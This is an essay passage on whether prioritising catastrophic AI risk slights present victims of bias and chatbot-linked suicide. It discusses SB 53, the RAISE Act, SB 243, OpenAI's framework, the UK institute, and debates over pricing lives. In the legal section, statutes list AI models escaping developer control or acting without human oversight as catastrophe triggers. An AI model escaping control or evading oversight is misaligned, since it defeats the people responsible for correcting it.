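But Tapper had asked about standing by colleagues, not about which danger was greater, so Hinton's ranking of the dangers works as an excuse. It is a poor excuse, because a company can treat a researcher unjustly whatever she studies. Hinton gave a better answer three months later, when he told Rolling Stone India that he had never dealt with Gebru at Google and had decided not to comment because colleagues he trusted disagreed about what had happened. If that was his real reason, the ranking does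 not explain his silence.

The public meaning of the exchange is harder to defend. Whittaker argued that anyone who keeps quiet while a company punishes people for raising concerns is tacitly endorsing the punishment. She also said that the people who raised specific concerns earliest were mostly women, especially women of color, and that the public took notice only when it heard from "the father". Margaret Mitchell, whom Google also forced out, made a similar complaint to the Associated Press. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that she called it a privilege to jump past discrimination and abuse that are "actively harming people" to something farther off. Given that history, a listener could fairly take Hinton's answer as one more dismissal.

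A few extra words would have prevented this. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award with Hinton and largely shares his fears, told O'Brien the same week that the short-term and long-term dangers are both very serious. Bengio had an easier question to answer, because nobody had asked him about a dismissed colleague.

When Rolling Stone later asked Hinton whether he stood by his position, he repeated that machines replacing humans as the leading intelligence would be a more serious threat to humanity than bias, but added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". More recently, he has also addressed a danger to present users. In another interview with Tapper, transcribed in Sozai's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns*, he called for mandatory safety testing of chatbots.

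Hinton told a Toronto conference in June 2023 that bias is "relatively easy to fix" compared with the other risks he listed, as long as people aim for a system much less biased than the one it replaces (Hall 2023, *Six Areas of Concern from the 'Godfather of AI'*). This may explain why he worries less about bias than about an AI takeover, but it is no reason to give bias a lower priority. Money spent on a problem does more good when the problem is easy to fix, so expected-value triage would tend to move bias up the list.

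### Legal thresholds for catastrophe

A law that counts harm only above a certain number of deaths seems to rank victims more formally than any remark could. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report on catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something like murder or theft.

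The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Neither definition covers the death of a single teenager who had been talking to a chatbot. One death is too few to qualify, and a conversation that encourages suicide does not obviously fit any of the three descriptions. Adam Raine's father asked for whom the stakes were low, and he could have asked the same about the threshold of "more than 50".

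The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) does cover such cases. It applies to companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across many conversations. Operators must have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

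| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | March 27, 2026 (final version) | October 13, 2025 |
| Who must comply | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | The same | Anyone who offers a companion chatbot to users in California |
| Minimum number of victims | More than 50 in one incident, unless property damage exceeds $1 billion | The same | None |
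| Who can sue over a breach | The Attorney General, though employees can sue over retaliation | The Attorney General | Anyone whom the breach injures |
| What a breach can cost | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later breach | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

California's AI laws suggest that the legislature did not think present victims mattered less than the victims of a future catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 two weeks after SB 53, and it gives people harmed by chatbots a right to sue that SB 53 does not give the survivors of a catastrophe. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also state that their duties add to those in other laws, so a family whose case falls below the threshold keeps every claim it already had.

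SB 53's threshold doesn't rank lives by expected value. Because the definition requires a single incident, 51 people who die together meet the numerical test, while a thousand who die in separate incidents never do. Expected-value triage would give the thousand more weight. The developer must also report an event that injures only one person, as a "critical safety incident", if the model caused the injury by escaping control. Legislators seem to have sorted failures by type and used the number to exclude smaller events.

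Legislators also lowered the number during drafting. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and an earlier version of the RAISE Act set it at 100 or more, according to BillTrack50's summary. Lowering the threshold does not mean that the legislators had come to value each victim twice as highly.

The legislature's stated reasons fit this interpretation. In the findings at the start of SB 53, it says it wants to track the most advanced systems and alert the public to serious harms from them without burdening smaller companies. Those are reasons to regulate certain developers in a certain way, and they imply nothing about whether a death from an ordinary chatbot is a lesser loss. A critic who claims that the legislature disregarded people at risk from ordinary chatbots would have to explain why it protected them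 in the other California law.

The word "catastrophic" can still hurt a bereaved parent. One who reads the definition without knowing about SB 243 may well conclude that the state does not regard one death as a catastrophe. On Anderson and Pildes's view, the parent's reaction and the rest of the state's conduct are both evidence of what the law means, and the reaction alone does not settle it.

That conduct has since become more explicit. In September 2026 Newsom signed another chatbot law, named after Adam Raine. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) lists risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls among the law's requirements. By default, companion chatbots must limit children to an hour of continuous use and two hours a day, whereas SB 243 had required only a reminder every three hours to take a break. Education Week's *New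 California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Raine's mother, Maria, at an event for the new laws with a photograph of her son. In New York, Senator Gonzalez introduced her to the Senate in May and praised her campaign for guardrails on chatbots, according to the transcript in New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2026).

Ceremonies take little effort and benefit politicians, so on their own they would show only that the states profess concern for present victims. The audits and time limits are better evidence, because companies have to pay for them and can be expected to lobby against them. A critic could also say that California should not have needed a second law within a year. That is a fair complaint about how well the first law protected children, but it does not bear on whom the legislature thought worth protecting.

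### Severe harm at OpenAI

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide when a model is too dangerous to release without special safeguards. The April 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It does not include self-harm by users as a tracked category.

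OpenAI handles self-harm through other rules and tests. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is around 1.2 million people. The figure does not show that ChatGPT made any of them suicidal, and many would have been in danger even if they had never used it. OpenAI also said it was adding tests for emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the self-harm tests it already ran on new models.

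So OpenAI can give the same answer as California, that one policy deals with catastrophes and others deal with users in distress. The answer is less convincing from OpenAI because it makes the product and therefore owes its users more than a legislature or a charity would. It is also less convincing because, with this many users at risk, deaths could in principle reach the thousands, so size alone does not explain why the framework excludes self-harm.

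The framework also requires a tracked risk to be new, meaning that people could not have caused the same harm without advanced AI. The harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI could argue that suicide long predates chatbots and that its engineers can correct a model that responds badly. These criteria may be a sensible way to decide which risks need a special procedure. But correcting the model helps only later users, and a parent might object to any definition of "remedy" that counts a child's death as remediable.

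The definition matters less than what each policy can make the company do. The framework requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with a high level of one of the tracked capabilities. If a bad result on a self-harm test can also delay a release, the two teams just have different jobs. But if only the catastrophe team can stop a launch, OpenAI has decided that the risk of catastrophe justifies a delay and the risk of self-harm does not.

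### The institute that stopped focusing on bias

When the British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it said the institute would explore all the risks of advanced AI, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the complete loss of human control. On February 14, 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on the most serious risks and "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

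The British announcement is closer to an explicit ranking than anything in SB 53, a law about weapons and cyberattacks that leaves bias to other laws. The announcement singled out bias, which the government had earlier included, and implied that it was not among the most serious risks. People who lose a job or a loan to a biased system could reasonably conclude that the government had considered their problem and decided it was no longer worth the institute's time.

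Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change. If he was right, the sentence about bias affected only what the public was told, which makes it an unusually pure case for an expressive objection.

The new priorities still cover some present victims, however. The government also created a team to study criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse, and the children in those images are present victims. Bias is still subject to discrimination law, which Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces. A research institute with a background in security may have little to add to that work.

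A less flattering explanation is that ministers wanted to please the United States. Three days earlier, both countries had declined to sign a declaration on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris, and the new American administration disliked talk of bias. If that was their motive, the ministers would be at fault even if they felt no contempt, like the legislators in Anderson and Pildes's example who disenfranchised Black citizens to please white voters. But the timing only suggests this motive, and dropping a research topic deprives people of much less than disenfranchisement does.

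### Lives that slower AI would cost

People who want AI to develop faster also rank harms and appeal to lives that might be saved in the future. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". His examples include new cures and fewer deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. The people AI might save in these ways would include many who are alive today.

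Andreessen's manifesto does not mention the people whom rushed products might harm, but it puts their protection below speed, because it condemns all slowing and most safety rules slow a release at least a little. Andreessen also lists "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "existential risk" as labels for a campaign of demoralization against technology. Trust and safety teams at technology companies deal with abuse, exploitation and self-harm. Because he attacks the people who do this work, Andreessen can't say that he is specializing in cures and leaving present victims to others.

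Andreessen's choice of words makes this worse. Someone who believes that delaying a cure is a form of murder should condemn releasing a product that kills people just as harshly, but he makes that charge only against people who slow AI down. The best explanation may be that he was writing a polemic and not thinking about chatbot users at all, but that would still be neglect.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a much more careful case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Everyone now alive will die, and a superintelligence might greatly extend their lives. In Bostrom's models, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many assumptions, the best course is to reach the capability quickly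 and then pause briefly before using it fully.

It is hard to find contempt in Bostrom's argument. He counts everyone's death as a loss, including the deaths of people whom AI harms along the way, and he takes seriously the danger that concerns his opponents. Nobody could opt out of superintelligence the way a patient can refuse surgery, but that objection is about consent, and it would be just as strong if every word of the argument were respectful.

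The three premises also apply to people who want AI to slow down. Someone with an incurable disease could say that a regulator who pauses AI development ranks the sick below the potential victims of a catastrophe, and tells them that they matter less. The regulator would presumably reply that the pause exists to protect people, including the sick, and that nobody thinks less of them. This is a good reply, but anyone who accepts it from the regulator should also accept it from a fund that passes over present victims to prevent a catastrophe, unless there is further evidence of how the fund regards those victims.

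### Telling a division of labor from a ranking of people

The main defense in most of these cases is that setting a threshold or specializing is a way to divide up work. A cancer charity does not insult people with heart disease, and a law on catastrophes does not insult people who suffer smaller disasters. This defense is sometimes true, but it is always convenient for whoever sets the priorities, so a critic needs evidence that would show when it is false.

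The defense of prioritizing catastrophic risk depends partly on whether someone else is protecting present victims, and with what powers and money. In American states, someone usually is. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* observes that most state AI laws and proposals deal with matters such as bias and discrimination, and treats the RAISE Act's focus on catastrophe as the exception. The defense would be much weaker if a legislature that passed a law on catastrophic risk then repealed SB 243 or left no one to enforce it.

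How a company ranks victims is easier to see when its teams compete for resources than when they don't. Two teams can have separate mission statements and still need the same engineers in the week before a launch. If the team working on self-harm loses every such dispute, and the minutes record that its cases are "only a few users", then the company is ranking people by its own stated reasons, as the critic claims. But it is ordinary management if the team sometimes loses because a weapon risk is more urgent that week and wins on other occasions.

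A critic can also ask whether the boundary would stay the same if different people were affected. For example, a company might refuse to treat harm to teenagers as a reason to delay a product, but delay it at once when the same fault affects its corporate clients. Neither expertise nor the size of the harm would explain the difference. Such comparisons are hard for outsiders to make because companies seldom publish their reasons for delays.

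Small courtesies also matter. A specialist organization that respects the people outside its remit will usually refer them to someone who can help, and explain that it can't help them because of its own limits. The British government could have said in one sentence that other regulators were better placed to deal with bias.

Even if every organization passes these tests, present victims can still be neglected, because each organization may sincerely believe that another is looking after them. Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026) argue in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* that something similar has happened in academic AI ethics, where interest in the rights of future robots has pushed documented harms to people into the background. They say explicitly that this can happen without anyone intending it. One sign, they argue, is that scholars treat harms to people mainly as technical imperfections,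 which is roughly how Hinton, in Toronto, spoke about bias. They are criticizing the debate on robot rights, not work on catastrophic risk. Whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms is a separate, empirical question.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organization, made a related point in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* when she asked whose needs come "front and center" in discussions of risk. The expressive argument is hard to apply when the answer concerns a whole field. On the accounts of group attitudes that Anderson and Pildes or Blackburn offer, a field can't hold present victims in contempt, because it has no board, takes no votes and has made no joint commitment. A government, however, is responsible for making sure that somebody does each job. If ministers know that no specialist's work covers present victims and do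 nothing about it, the victims have a complaint of neglect against the ministers, even if no specialist has ever ranked them below anyone.

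## Dignity and the pricing of lives

The dignitary objection is to comparing people's lives, however respectfully a fund explains the comparison. Its usual source is Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which distinguishes things that have a price from things that have a dignity.

### Price and dignity

For Kant, a thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it. A thing with no equivalent is above all price and has dignity. Skill and hard work have a market price because they serve people's needs, while wit has a "fancy price" because people enjoy it without needing it. Keeping a promise on principle has an inner worth that no amount of skill or wit could replace, and human beings have dignity because they are capable of morality.

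Things can have a price in this sense without involving money. A farmer who swaps one cow for another just as good treats the cows as equivalents, though no money is exchanged. A fund could also treat people as having a price without mentioning dollars, if it regarded one person's survival as making up for another's death. Counting lives does this only if it treats people as replaceable, and whether it does needs a separate argument.

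People who appeal to dignity mean different things by it. Some mean inner worth, but treating that worth as a huge, perhaps infinite, amount of value does not help present victims. If the value is infinite, a one-in-ten-million chance of gaining it has the same expected value as a certainty, and saving one person is worth as much as saving 8 billion, so the fund could no longer rank any life-saving project above another.

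Bader argues in *The dignity of humanity* that dignity is a status, not an amount of value. Kant asks people to act only on principles that everyone could act on, and on Bader's reading, humanity makes someone part of that "everyone". Two people together therefore do not have twice as much dignity as one. A ranking would violate equal status if it gave some people's lives less weight than others'. The fund gives each life the same weight, so it does not violate equal status in this way, although a critic can still argue that equal status requires more than equal weights.

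Lawyers often use "dignity" to mean a claim to respectful treatment in particular dealings. A prison violates dignity in this sense if it fails to prevent rape, as does a public building if disabled visitors can't use its bathrooms without humiliation. An AI company would also violate it by answering a dead user's parents with a form letter, even if the company had not priced or compared anyone's life. An objection based on this sense of dignity is close to the expressive objection.

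### How a regulator arrives at $10 million

American agencies put a dollar value on preventing deaths when they compare the costs and benefits of safety rules. Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying from a pollutant, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Dividing the payment by the risk gives the value of a statistical life:

$100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

A value of a statistical life of $10 million means that a group would together pay $10 million to remove a risk that would kill one of them on average. Nobody in the group has offered $10 million for their own life or agreed to die for that sum. Sunstein (2023), in *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life*, suggests that the idea might be a little more lovable if it were called the value of a statistical mortality risk.

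Agencies estimate the value of a statistical life mostly from the extra wages workers receive for risky jobs. In *The value of a statistical life* (2013), Sunstein gives the example of workers who must be paid an extra $900 to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, which implies a value of $9 million. The Department of Transportation adopted $9.1 million that year. But agencies long relied on early labor studies whose estimates ranged from $0.7 million to $16.3 million, so an official's choice of study could change the value of the same rule by a factor of 23.

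Survey estimates can also depend on whether people are asked to pay to remove a risk or be paid to accept one. People may be willing to pay only $25 to eliminate a risk of 1 in 100,000 but demand $100 to accept a new risk of the same size, which would put the value of a statistical life at either $2.5 million or $10 million. Wage studies largely avoid this problem, but they assume that workers know the risks and that researchers can isolate the part of pay that compensates for them.

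The value of a statistical life also differs from the cost of saving a life. The $4,000 per life that Greaves and MacAskill give for bednets is a cost and does not measure what a life is worth. Jones's figure of about $10 million per expected death avoided is a price, because Jones uses it to decide how much safety is worth buying.

### Objections to money and objections to comparison

The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling attacked the pricing of lives in *Pricing the Priceless* (2002), a law review article they developed into the book *Priceless*. Sunstein reviewed the book unfavorably, but at length, in The New Republic under the title *Your Money or Your Life*.

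Several of the arguments Sunstein reports concern the use of wages to value lives. Workers often know little about the dangers of their jobs and have few alternatives, so their wages do not show what they think safety is worth. Unionized workers are paid so much more for taking risks that some economists' estimates of the value of a life are more than twice as high for them as for nonunion workers. White workers are also paid far more for taking risks than African American workers. And wage studies measure only what people will accept for risks to themselves, though those people might pay much more to protect a child or a friend.

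All of these arguments no longer apply once an agency simply counts deaths, but Ackerman and Heinzerling's other arguments still do. About 3,000 people died in the attacks of September 11, 2001, roughly a tenth as many as die by suicide in the United States each year, yet few Americans thought the attacks deserved only a tenth of the attention. Ackerman and Heinzerling think this reaction made sense, because people reasonably care whether a danger is involuntary, uncontrollable or man-made, and whether it falls on the poor while others benefit. They also ask whether a company that endangers people is "pardoned for its sins" once it has spent $6.1 million per statistical life on safety.

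Elizabeth Anderson's criticism starts with the more basic question of what it is to value something. *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) rejects the view that every good calls for the same attitude in different amounts. Admiration depends on merit, so people do not admire musicians who lack skill. But parents can love an infant even if it has no valuable qualities, and may even dote on an ugly face.

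In the chapter *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Safety, and Environmental Quality*, Anderson argues that human life and the environment should not be regarded as mere commodities. An analyst who values them only as commodities overlooks their roles in public life. Similarly, if someone asked her friends what they would pay for her company, their answers probably wouldn't show how much they valued her friendship.

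Anderson's pluralism makes it hard to justify exchanging lives for dollars, because these are goods of different kinds. It is a much weaker objection to exchanging lives for lives. A board that prefers saving 800 people to saving 200 might respect all 1,000 in the same way. To condemn that choice, a critic must also show that respecting persons is incompatible with trying to save as many as possible, and the difference between lives and commodities does not establish this.

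### What still applies when a fund only counts

The invented fund could use its $100 million to prevent the chatbot deaths, at $500,000 per life, or to reduce the catastrophe risk by one in ten million, at $125,000 per expected life. Choosing the catastrophe option implies only that the money could do more there, not that a chatbot user's life is worth less than $500,000. The board would be ranking lives against money if it left the $100 million in the bank or spent it on a new headquarters.

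Companies often weigh lives against money. When an AI developer decides whether to delay a launch to fix how its chatbot answers suicidal users, it is usually weighing their safety against revenue, not against saving other people. The objection to pricing lives therefore applies more strongly to a developer rushing to launch than to a charitable fund, even if the developer has never heard of the value of a statistical life.

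A fund also needs an exchange rate when it compares different kinds of harm. A count of deaths leaves out harms such as Porcha Woodruff's wrongful arrest. To rank wrongful arrests against deaths, a board must decide how many arrests are as bad as one death. Whether it uses dollars, points or years of healthy life, it gives arrests and deaths a common measure, which is the subject of Kant's definition of price. A board that finds this intolerable can keep a separate budget for wrongful arrests, but it must still decide how large that budget should be.

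Counting lives also leaves open whether later good deeds can excuse a wrong. Suppose a company's chatbot kills one user and the company then pays to prevent 50 deaths from malaria. The net gain is 49 lives, but the dead user's family would be right to say that the company has not settled anything with them, because a count of lives does not record who caused a death or who owes whom a remedy.

Ackerman and Heinzerling's argument against discounting future lives, however, helps the other side. Regulators had commonly discounted future deaths like money, at 7% a year, so that preventing 1,000 cancers in twenty years counted as preventing about 260 now. Ackerman and Heinzerling find this appalling, because lives cannot earn interest in a bank. But at 7%, preventing 1,000 deaths a century from now counts for little more than preventing one today. Dropping the discount in the name of dignity therefore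 removes one of the main obstacles to letting future generations dominate the calculation.

Their alternative to cost-benefit analysis has a similar effect. They want regulators to attend to worst cases and risk overinvesting in protection, as they say the United States did in its Cold War military spending. Applying that advice to AI could easily mean spending the whole $100 million on the catastrophe option. Someone can therefore reject every price on a human life and still rank present victims last.

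### Pricing risks instead of people

Sunstein's main reply is that agencies value reductions in risk, not lives. They decide, for example, that it is worth spending $60 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk from someone's drinking water. People make similar decisions about their own safety whenever they buy a car, and nobody thinks that someone who declines an expensive safety feature has put a price on his own dignity.

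The reply that regulators price small risks rather than lives has a limit, because small risks to many people add up to many deaths. If a regulator leaves a 1-in-100,000 risk in place for 300 million people, about 3,000 of them can be expected to die. The philosopher John Broome is also suspicious of the move from lives to risks. Traditional cost-benefit analysis measures a loss by the money that would compensate the loser. Since hardly any sum would compensate someone for certain death, the analysis rejects any project that causes a death, however much good the project does. *How to value a person’s life* argues that economists should have concluded that compensation is a poor measure of value. Instead, they kept the theory and switched to valuing risks, which gave them manageable numbers.

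Sunstein also claims that respect for persons favors using what people will pay. In what he calls the easy cases, the people a rule protects bear its whole cost. If they would pay at most $60 to remove a risk, a rule that adds $100 to their water bills makes them buy something they do not want. He says regulators who override people's informed choices in this way are "insulting their autonomy". This argument is also an expressive objection, but against those who refuse to use prices.

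Valuing lives by what people would pay to reduce their risk is seldom straightforward for chatbot safety, because users often do not know the risk and the company may be the one paying to reduce it. The method is even less suited to people not yet born, who cannot pay for anything, so any value an analyst gives their survival comes from people alive today.

Sunstein concedes in the review that valuing every life at $6.1 million is "quite crude", that some kinds of death cause more concern than others, and that regulators had not thought hard enough about discounting. But he insists that an agency implies a value for a life whenever it stops tightening a standard. If a stricter limit on arsenic in water would cost $900 million a year and prevent five deaths, an agency that rejects it has declined to spend $180 million per death prevented, even if nobody calculates that figure. He would prefer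 agencies to be open about this.

### Weighing dignity without a price

President Obama's Executive Order 13563 (2011) let agencies consider human dignity when they assess a regulation. Posner observes in *Dignity as a Value in Cost-Benefit Analysis by Rachel Bayefsky* that the order implicitly authorized them to issue a rule that advances dignity even if it fails a formal cost-benefit test.

*Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis* (Bayefsky, 2014), the article Posner was discussing, deals with how an agency could do this. It describes an official analysis of accessible bathrooms, in which one type would be worth its cost only if disabled users got a little under five cents' worth of safety, independence and freedom from humiliation from each visit. This test does not separate dignity from safety and independence, although it sounds easy to pass. Bayefsky proposes that agencies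 price a rule's costs, leave its dignitary benefits unpriced, and weigh one against the other.

One objection is that an agency that accepts $50 million in costs to protect dignity has thereby valued it at $50 million or more. Bayefsky answers that declining to state a price still matters because it leaves room for a moral remainder, a loss that nobody has paid for. A buyer and seller who agree on a price have nothing left to regret, but an agency that decides it cannot afford to protect someone's dignity should not feel that the matter is settled.

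Bayefsky considers whether pricing dignity is wrong because it insults people or because it encourages them to treat more of life as merchandise. Her main objection is that pricing gives dignity the wrong kind of value, which would be a mistake even if nobody felt insulted. She also denies that refusing to price something means valuing it at zero. For example, a parent who won't name a sum for a child's life may still be willing to spend everything she has to save the child.

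In *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Posner and Sunstein argue that people suffer a real loss when a policy violates their moral values, and that agencies should measure this loss by what people would pay to prevent it. This would at least stop agencies from ignoring such values, as they sometimes do. But this method makes the protection of an unpopular group depend on how much the public cares about it. Even if most voters would pay nothing to prevent rape in prisons, that would not change what prisoners are owed.

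Bayefsky's proposal would suit a fund whose board regrets what it cannot pay for. The board could choose the catastrophe option, say openly that the people it passed over have lost something the 800 expected lives do not make up for, and keep looking for a way to help them. A strict Kantian may still object that the fund let its budget override dignity. But a view that never allows cost to override dignity would require the fund to spend without limit on the first victim it met.

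### A discount for people over 70

In an analysis for its Clear Skies proposal on air pollution, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) valued the life of a person over 70 at $2.3 million and a younger person's at $3.7 million, according to Reason's *Cost of Living* (2003). Protesters in Los Angeles wore stickers advertising a 37% senior discount, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*. On May 7, 2003, the EPA's head, Christine Todd Whitman, announced that the agency would stop using the age adjustment, according to *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors*, a statement on the website of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

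The EPA had recently used $6.1 million per life, so the $3.7 million for younger adults was itself a cut of about 39%. The protesters made no stickers about that cut. They objected to a lower number for one group, which suggests that they cared more about equal status than about whether lives should have a price at all.

They also had a practical reason to object. Older people stood to gain much of the benefit from cleaner air, so valuing their lives less made the case for protecting them look weaker. The EPA put the benefits of Clear Skies at $93 billion in its main analysis and $11 billion in a second that applied the discount. Although the discount drew the anger, other assumptions must explain most of that difference, because a 37% cut would have left almost $59 billion even if everyone saved had been over 70.

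The EPA's science advisers later blamed a "failure of communication", in a passage that Sunstein quotes in his 2013 article. They thought the public had confused the intrinsic value of human beings with differences in what people would pay to reduce a risk. That distinction is correct as economics, but the EPA had published different prices for two groups of citizens, and people could fairly see a ranking in them whatever the economists intended. Health systems that count quality-adjusted life years face a similar complaint.

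Expected-value triage can avoid this by giving every life the same weight. A fund that counted years of life instead would put more weight on a teenager killed after using a chatbot than on most adults a catastrophe would kill. Present victims could then gain from the kind of adjustment that the protesters called insulting.

### Leaving lives unpriced

In January 2026 the EPA moved to stop pricing lives in some air pollution rules, as opponents of the practice had long asked, though apparently not for their reasons. Joselow (2026), in *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution*, revealed that the agency planned to stop counting the benefits of avoided deaths and illnesses when limiting fine particles and ozone, while still calculating the cost to industry. WGBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) traced the change to the analysis behind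 a new rule that weakened pollution limits for power plant turbines.

The EPA said its past estimates were too uncertain, Bloomberg Law reported in *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The agency did not deny that air pollution shortens lives, according to Great Lakes Now. It told the Associated Press, in a story Newsday carried, that it would not put a money value on the effects "at this time". Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, insisted that the agency would still consider lives saved when setting limits, ABC News (2026) reported.

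This resembles Bayefsky's proposal in form, because the agency prices the costs, leaves the lives unpriced, and says that it considers both. The journalist Umair Irfan criticized the change as favoring polluters over people. Irfan wrote that the agency would assess rules "without attaching a price tag to human life", which a follower of Kant could read as praise.

A hypothetical rule illustrates what the agency gave up. It would cost industry $1 billion a year and prevent 300 deaths, with each statistical life valued at $10 million.

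| How the agency treats the deaths | Benefits in the analysis | Costs in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and prices them | 300 deaths avoided, worth $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Counts but does not price them | 300 deaths avoided | $1 billion |
| Neither counts nor prices them | Less pollution | $1 billion |

If the agency counts the deaths but puts no dollar value on them, readers can still work out that the rule costs about $3.3 million per death avoided, and argue about whether that is too much. If it does not count them, readers learn only what the rule costs and that the air will be cleaner. ABC News reported that the agency would keep quantifying emissions, and Great Lakes Now reported that it would no longer quantify the health benefits. Going by these reports, the new practice is much closer to the bottom row than Zeldin's assurance suggests.

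Uncertainty is a weak reason for going that far. An agency that doubts its estimate of 300 deaths can publish a range, such as 100 to 500, and preventing even 100 deaths, valued at $10 million each, would cover the rule's cost. The agency kept its estimates of the cost to industry, which are also uncertain.

Zeldin could still be right if officials sometimes adopt an expensive limit because of the lives it saves, and explain why those lives justified the cost. If they never do, the agency has stopped considering the lives it doesn't price. Similarly, an AI fund that calls present victims beyond price should be able to say how many there are, what helping them would cost, and which grant it made differently because of them.

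## Courts and health systems that had to rank lives

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, begins by declaring human dignity inviolable. German judges have therefore had to work out what Kant's contrast between price and dignity requires of a government that cannot protect everyone.

### The hijacked airliner

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small plane and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank's headquarters in Frankfurt. He landed without hurting anyone, but the incident and the attacks of September 11, 2001 led Germany to pass the Aviation Security Act in 2005. The act let the defense minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could prevent the attack.

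The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared this power void on two grounds. The Basic Law does not allow the federal government to use military weapons against disasters of this kind, so parliament had no authority to pass the provision. The provision also violated the right to life, read together with the guarantee of dignity, where innocent people were on board. The state would be treating passengers and crew as "mere objects" if it killed them as a means to save others.

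The Court held that the Basic Law protects each life equally, however long the person has left to live. Someone who only counts lives would shoot the plane down, because 200 passengers who will die within minutes whatever happens lose very little, and doing so may save thousands of people on the ground. The Court also doubted that a minister could know the passengers were doomed. A pilots' association had testified that fighter crews can see very little of what is happening inside another plane, so the minister would be acting on suspicion. Better surveillance might resolve that doubt, but it would not affect the principle of equal protection.

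The Court did not object on dignity grounds to shooting down a plane that carried only the attackers. They are responsible for the danger and can end it by giving up, so the state treats them as people who answer for their own choices. This reasoning doesn't depend on how many lives are at stake either.

The ruling concerns killing and doesn't settle how a government should distribute help. The people on the ground also had a right to protection, and the Court gave the state wide discretion over how to protect them, as long as the means were constitutional. A fund that spends $100 million on preventing a catastrophe leaves chatbot users without help they might have had, but it doesn't kill them. That may still be wrong, but not for the reason the Court gave.

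An AI company that releases a faulty product to learn from its failures is closer to the air force, because it creates the danger. But the company does not intend anyone's death, and unlike the trapped passengers, most users can stop using the product.

The Court also left open a question that matters for catastrophic risk: whether citizens must sacrifice their lives if this is the only way to save the community and its legal order from destruction. Some people had argued that they must. The Court said it did not need to decide this, because an attack with a single plane does not threaten the existence of the state.

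### Disabled patients and scarce intensive care

Eight people with disabilities feared that doctors would pass them over if the COVID-19 pandemic filled Germany's intensive care units. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in their favor in its *Order of the First Senate of 16 December 2021* (2021). It found that parliament had violated Article 3 of the Basic Law, which forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability, by doing nothing to protect disabled patients from a real risk to their lives.

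The complainants also suggested that this inaction might violate their dignity, but the decision does not rest on that claim. When the Court later considered what parliament could do next, it cited its 2006 ruling and repeated that respect for dignity prohibits weighing life against life. It added that this does not categorically prevent parliament from setting criteria for who receives scarce, life-saving treatment.

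One criterion the Court accepts is the patient's chance of surviving the acute illness with intensive care. In its view, a doctor who compares these chances is not judging what anyone's life is worth. Suppose two patients would die without the last ventilator, and one has an 80% chance of surviving with it and the other 40%. Across a hundred such pairs, about 80 people would live if doctors always chose the patient with the better chance, and about 60 if they tossed a coin. The criterion would therefore save the most people in these cases, although the Court never says that doctors must do so.

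The Federal Constitutional Court objected to using long-term survival to choose between patients. If two patients each have an 80% chance of leaving intensive care alive, but one can expect to live another 40 years and the other ten, a system that counts years of life would choose the first. The Court said such a system would regularly put people last if a disability shortened their life expectancy, or if doctors merely assumed it did. It would aim at maximizing lifespans instead of at the patient's survival.

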